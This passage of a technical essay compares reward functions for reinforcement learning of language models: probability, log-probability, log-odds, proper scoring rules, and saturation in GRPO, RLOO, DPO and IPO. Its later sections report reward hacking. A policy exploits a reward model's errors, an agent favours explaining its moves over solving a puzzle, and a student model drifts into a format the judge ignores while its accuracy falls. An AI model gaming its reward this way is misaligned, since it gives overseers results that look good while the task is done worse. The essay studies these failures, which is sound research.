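| Log-odds | −1.07 | −0.68 | 0.23 | 1.53 |

The advantages for $p$ and $\log p$ are identical to two decimal places. The four probabilities differ by less than 0.01, but the advantages aren't small because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which rescales any spread to the same size. Compression therefore changes which responses get the credit without weakening the update. Here, $p$ and $\log p$ mainly penalize the worst response, while log-odds mainly reinforce the best.

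Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, object that this division puts advantages on the same scale whether the model already answers a question as intended or is far off. They divided instead by a running average shared across questions, but in their test on a small vision model, the difference from GRPO's usual scale was within the variation between training runs. RLOO doesn't divide at all, so a compressed reward does produce a small update under RLOO.

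### The probability of a known answer

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards using RLOO on two 3-billion-parameter models. The model writes its reasoning, and the procedure then computes the probability of the reference answer given that reasoning, without sampling or checking an answer. For comparison, they trained with a standard reward that checks whether a sampled answer matches the reference.

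The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-3B on two sets of short-answer mathematics problems. It gives success rates both when the model always takes the most likely token and when it samples tokens in proportion to their probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token of the reference answer, so the best possible value is 1.

| Problems and reward | Right, likeliest tokens | Right, sampled | Perplexity |
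|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, exact match | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| MATH, $p$ | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| MATH, $\log p$ | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| DeepScaleR, exact match | 38.3% | 38.6% | 34.85 |
| DeepScaleR, $p$ | 38.7% | 36.8% | 15.28 |
| DeepScaleR, $\log p$ | 37.9% | 25.8% | 1.80 |

When the model always picks the most likely token, the choice of reward hardly affects accuracy. The model trained on $\log p$ has by far the best perplexity, but it loses 12 to 13 percentage points when it samples its answer, because it leaves some probability on every plausible alternative.

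The two rewards differ much more on long answers. If each token of a 100-token proof has a probability of about one third, the whole proof has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, and differences between such numbers are too small for RLOO to learn from. The table gives perplexities on proofs and on general instructions, with supervised fine-tuning (training directly on the reference answers, without reasoning) in the last column.

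| Model and answers | Before training | $p$ | Mean $p$ per token | $\log p$ | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that did well in every setting. On long answers, though, it only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the reasoning nearly disappeared. Llama's reasoning before a proof shrank from 474 tokens to 9, counting formatting tokens.

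The gradients suggest why. Write $z$ for the reasoning, $x$ for the prompt and $p$ for the probability of the reference answer after both. Then

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\log p] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) + \nabla\log p\big]$$

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[p] = \mathbb{E}\big[p\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) + p\,\nabla\log p\big]$$

In each line, the first term changes the reasoning and the second trains the model directly on the reference answer. With $p$ as the reward, both terms carry a factor of $p$, so both vanish for a long answer. With $\log p$, the second term is exactly the supervised one and has no factor of $p$ to shrink it. Most of the gain on long answers probably comes from that term, so those results are weak evidence about whether $\log p$ teaches a model to reason.

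The logarithm may have encouraged the collapse. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the same question, so the reward favoured it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no such correlation for $p$, because compression near 0 hides it. Penalties for short reasoning kept the reasoning longer but made the answers worse. They mention an earlier study in which a similar reward beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers after about ten times as much training.

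The mean probability per token also avoids tiny products, and it did almost as well as the logarithm in the table above. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, prefer the mean because one unexpected word can dominate a product. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five and adds 1.61 to its logarithm, but raises the mean only from 0.537 to 0.550. The first token's probability may be low just because it is a synonym for the word the model would have used.

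Yu and colleagues also subtract the score the reference answer gets without any reasoning, to isolate what the reasoning adds, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Their Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based checker and 49.4% for a method that uses the probability of the whole answer. The methods differ in other ways, including a filter that drops prompts whose rewards barely vary, so the gain may not all come from the averaging.

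*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) keeps the goal of exact matching but gives partial credit for near misses. The reward is the probability that the model would give the reference answer after the kind of reasoning that leads it to the answer it gave. For a problem whose answer is 14, the response 14 received 0.752, 13 received 0.313 and 94 received 0.00004. The reward stays between 0 and 1, and its average equals the probability of an exact match. It distinguishes between wrong answers, but it must still vary little for a model that is nearly always right, because every reward is then close to 1.

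### All four forms in one pilot

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compares all four forms directly. A small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers a question, and a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimates the probability that it wrote the response. The student's reward rises with this probability. Neither model is given the right answer, but the stronger model tends to assign higher probabilities to correct responses than to wrong ones.

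In a pilot, the researchers used GRPO to train models with each form of the reward for 374 updates on school mathematics and on programming. They tested each model on about 300 problems per task, halfway through and at the end, and kept the better result.

| Reward | Gain on mathematics | Gain on programming | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ | 21.0 points | 5.7 points | 13.3 points |
| Log-odds | 15.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
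| $p$ | 17.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Verdict | 11.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Log-probability performed best on both tasks, while $p$ did better than log-odds on one and worse on the other. But the pilot used one random seed. The standard error of each mean gain is about 2 points, excluding variation between seeds, and in the main experiments the standard deviation between seeds reached 4 points for several methods. The pilot also provides little evidence about saturation near 1, because the stronger model initially gave the student's responses an average probability of only 0.32 on mathematics and 0.35 on programming.

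A reward of 1 or 0 can lose its contrast, as the main experiments show. The comparison reward there came from a program that checked the answer. In one of three runs on commonsense questions, the student's responses shrank within 15 steps to four tokens with no explanation, such as "Answer: B". Four such responses to the same question almost always agreed, so in 87% to 98% of the groups every response got the same reward. The run still ended at 67.9% accuracy, up from 57.9% before training, while the other two runs ended at 68.9% and 70.3%.

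Across the four tasks, the checker gave all four responses the same reward in 74% to 93% of groups, while $\log p$ did so in at most 1.1%. Yet the checker produced better models on mathematics (71.9% against 68.8%) and programming (47.0% against 44.3%). A reward that always distinguishes responses will sometimes rank them wrongly. In one run, right responses had a higher average reward than wrong ones on only 71% to 90% of the questions that had both, depending on the task.

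The quality of the probability may matter more than the function applied to it. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained a small model to answer questions, with the probability a judge gave each answer as the only reward. The judge can pass its input through the same layers up to eight times before scoring an answer. Training with the eight-pass judge raised the share of correct answers from 37.0% to 52.1%, while training with the one-pass judge raised it only to 37.5%. The reward was $p$ in both cases, but early in training the one-pass judge was worse at separating answers that matched the reference from the rest (AUROC 0.78 against 0.90).

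### Rewards for stated beliefs

A different problem arises when the model reports a probability and training rewards the report. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is $q$ and the model reports $r$. If the reward is the log-odds that the report gave to the actual outcome, the model earns $\log(r/(1-r))$ when the outcome is "yes" and the negative of that when it is "no". The expected reward is

$$q\log\frac{r}{1-r} - (1-q)\log\frac{r}{1-r} = (2q-1)\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

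If $q$ is above one half, this expected reward rises without limit as $r$ approaches 1, so a model that is right 51% of the time does best by outputting a probability as close to 1 as possible. Using the probability itself as the reward has the same fault in a milder form, since the expected reward $(1-q) + (2q-1)r$ is also highest at $r = 1$.

A proper scoring rule is one whose expected reward is highest when the report equals the true chance. The log score uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Setting the slope of its expected value to zero gives

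$$\frac{q}{r} - \frac{1-q}{1-r} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = q$$

The negated Brier score, used as a reward, has an expected slope of $2(q-r)$, which is also zero at $r = q$. The table gives the expected rewards when the true chance is 0.9.

| Report | $p$ | Log-odds | Log score | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.820 | 1.76 | −0.325 | −0.090 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 3.68 | −0.470 | −0.098 |
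| 0.9999 | 0.900 | 7.37 | −0.921 | −0.100 |

Only the last two columns peak at the honest report. They differ in how they treat confident errors. If the model reports 0.9999 and the outcome is "no", the log score is −9.21 and would fall without limit as the report approached 1, while the Brier reward can't go below −1. This limit protects training from a few extreme cases, such as mislabelled examples, but it brings saturation back, so the Brier reward barely corrects a model that is certain and wrong. For this error, the slope with respect to the model's log-odds is −1.00 for the log score and −0.0002 for the Brier reward.

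Gan and colleagues trained their judge on the sum of the two scores. Dropping the Brier part raised its expected calibration error from 0.093 to 0.104. They also tried a reward that needs only sampled answers: 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability $p(a)$ that the model gave to the answer it sampled. With $d(a)$ for correctness, the average update is

$$\sum_a p(a)\,[d(a)-p(a)]\,\nabla\log p(a) = -\nabla\,\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a [p(a)-d(a)]^2$$

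which improves the Brier score. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because with two options it would discard how far the stated probability was from the outcome. Accuracy was nearly the same as with supervised training (71.7% against 72.0%), and the calibration error fell to 0.076. On questions whose key evidence was missing, however, the model gave a confident answer more often, in 21.6% of cases instead of 17.5%.

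A logarithm alone doesn't make a reward proper. Noh and colleagues wanted a model to match a target distribution over several options. Rewarding each sampled option with the logarithm of its target probability pushes the model to put all its probability on the option with the largest target probability. Subtracting the logarithm of the model's own probability for the sampled option makes the expected reward highest when the two distributions match.

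Scoring rules also explain the pattern in the mathematics results. The log-probability of the reference answer is a log score, so it trains the model to spread its probability over answers that might be right, which lowers perplexity. Sampling from that spread produces more wrong answers. Rewarding $p$ instead favours putting all the probability on the most likely answer, so sampling reduces accuracy less. The difference hardly matters for a system that always outputs its top answer, but $\log p$ is better for a monitor that reads the probabilities.

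### Saturation in preference training

Preference training uses pairs of responses in which people chose one over the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), known as DPO, trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. With $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before training, it defines a reward margin $m$ and a logistic loss:

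$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right], \qquad L = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The margin acts as the log-odds that people prefer the chosen response, and the loss is the negative log of the probability $p$ of that preference. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is therefore $-(1-p)$ again. Its size is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.011 at a margin of 4.5, so pairs that the model already ranks confidently in the labelled order have little influence on training. For a mislabelled pair that the model confidently ranks the other way, at a margin of −4.5, the size is 0.989.

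The slope fades but never reaches zero, so the margin can keep growing. Azar and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out what this means when every label for a pair agrees, as happens whenever people compared the pair only once. The loss is then lowest at an infinite margin, which gives the rejected response a probability of zero however large $\beta$ is, although $\beta$ is supposed to keep the model close to its starting point. Their alternative, IPO, sets a target for the margin. With $h$ for the bracket in the formula above, the loss is

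$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target margin is 5. The slope is zero there too, but if the margin reaches 7, the loss pushes it back toward 5. IPO thus replaces a weakening push toward certainty with a fixed target that the designer has to choose.

### The case for saturating on purpose

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its faults instead of doing the task better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a model trained on people's preferences. The difference between its scores for two responses estimates the log-odds that people would prefer the first. A policy can push its scores far beyond any in the training data, where the estimate may be wrong.

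Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. They subtract a reference response's score from the score of the policy's response, treat the difference as log-odds, and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising them from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016, so the policy gains little from pushing an already high score further. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to general instructions, their method's win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than those of competing methods.

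This protection depends on the training algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which scales small differences near 1 back up to full size. A designer who wants the reward to fade therefore also needs an algorithm that preserves the reward's scale, such as RLOO.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, found experimental support for bounding the reward in a different setting. They trained an agent that acts in simple simulated worlds and then scores each possible action, from −5 to 5, by how well it explains what changed. The agent earns extra reward when its scores favour the action it took. On a task of crossing a frozen lake, the success rate was about 0.30 with a reward for naming the right action and about 0.53 with a log-probability reward. The best result came from a bounded margin, calculated by subtracting the highest other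 score from the score of the action taken and dividing the difference by 10.

With four possible actions, they measured log-probability relative to a random guess, so the reward could not exceed 1.39. In their example, a confident mistake received −8.61 under this reward and −1 under the bounded one. They argue that such large penalties made training unstable, and that scaling them down would also have made the positive rewards negligible. Because the two rewards differed so much in size, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bound from that of scale.

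Bounding a reward doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues gave the bounded reward too much weight, it reached its ceiling early and the success rate on a box-pushing puzzle fell from 0.58 to 0.29, because the agent had learned to prioritize explaining its moves over solving the puzzle. In the Turing-test study, *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, training on database queries raised the judge's average probability for wrong answers from about 0.38 to 0.48, while the average for correct answers stayed near 0.95. When GPT-5 Mini acted as the judge on mathematics, it claimed 85% of the student's responses from the start. The student's accuracy then fell from 55.7% to 33.1%, mainly because the student drifted into a format that the answer checker rejected and the judge didn't penalize.

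### An experiment to choose between them

A useful comparison would train the same model with each of the four rewards, and with log-odds capped at some value such as 4. Each reward should be tested with and without GRPO's division. The average update size should be matched across rewards in the runs without it, because otherwise a reward might do better only because its values are larger. If the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points, as in parts of the Turing-test study, each reward would need about 16 seeds to give an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two rewards.

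The researchers should group the prompts by the probability at the start of training: below 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.95, and above 0.95. In the lowest group, $\log p$ should beat $p$ if its advantage comes from the signal near 0. In the highest group, $\log p$ and $p$ should perform alike, and only better performance with log-odds could show that compression had hidden a useful training signal.

The researchers should run the whole comparison twice, once with the probability of a known answer and once with a judge's probability, and check the answers independently both times. If uncapped log-odds improved accuracy on confident prompts with known answers, the model would be losing useful training to saturation. If they raised the judge's probability but not accuracy, that would favour a reward that levels off. The researchers should also measure calibration, and success both when the model picks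 the most likely tokens and when it samples, because the mathematics results show that a reward can improve one of these measures and harm another.
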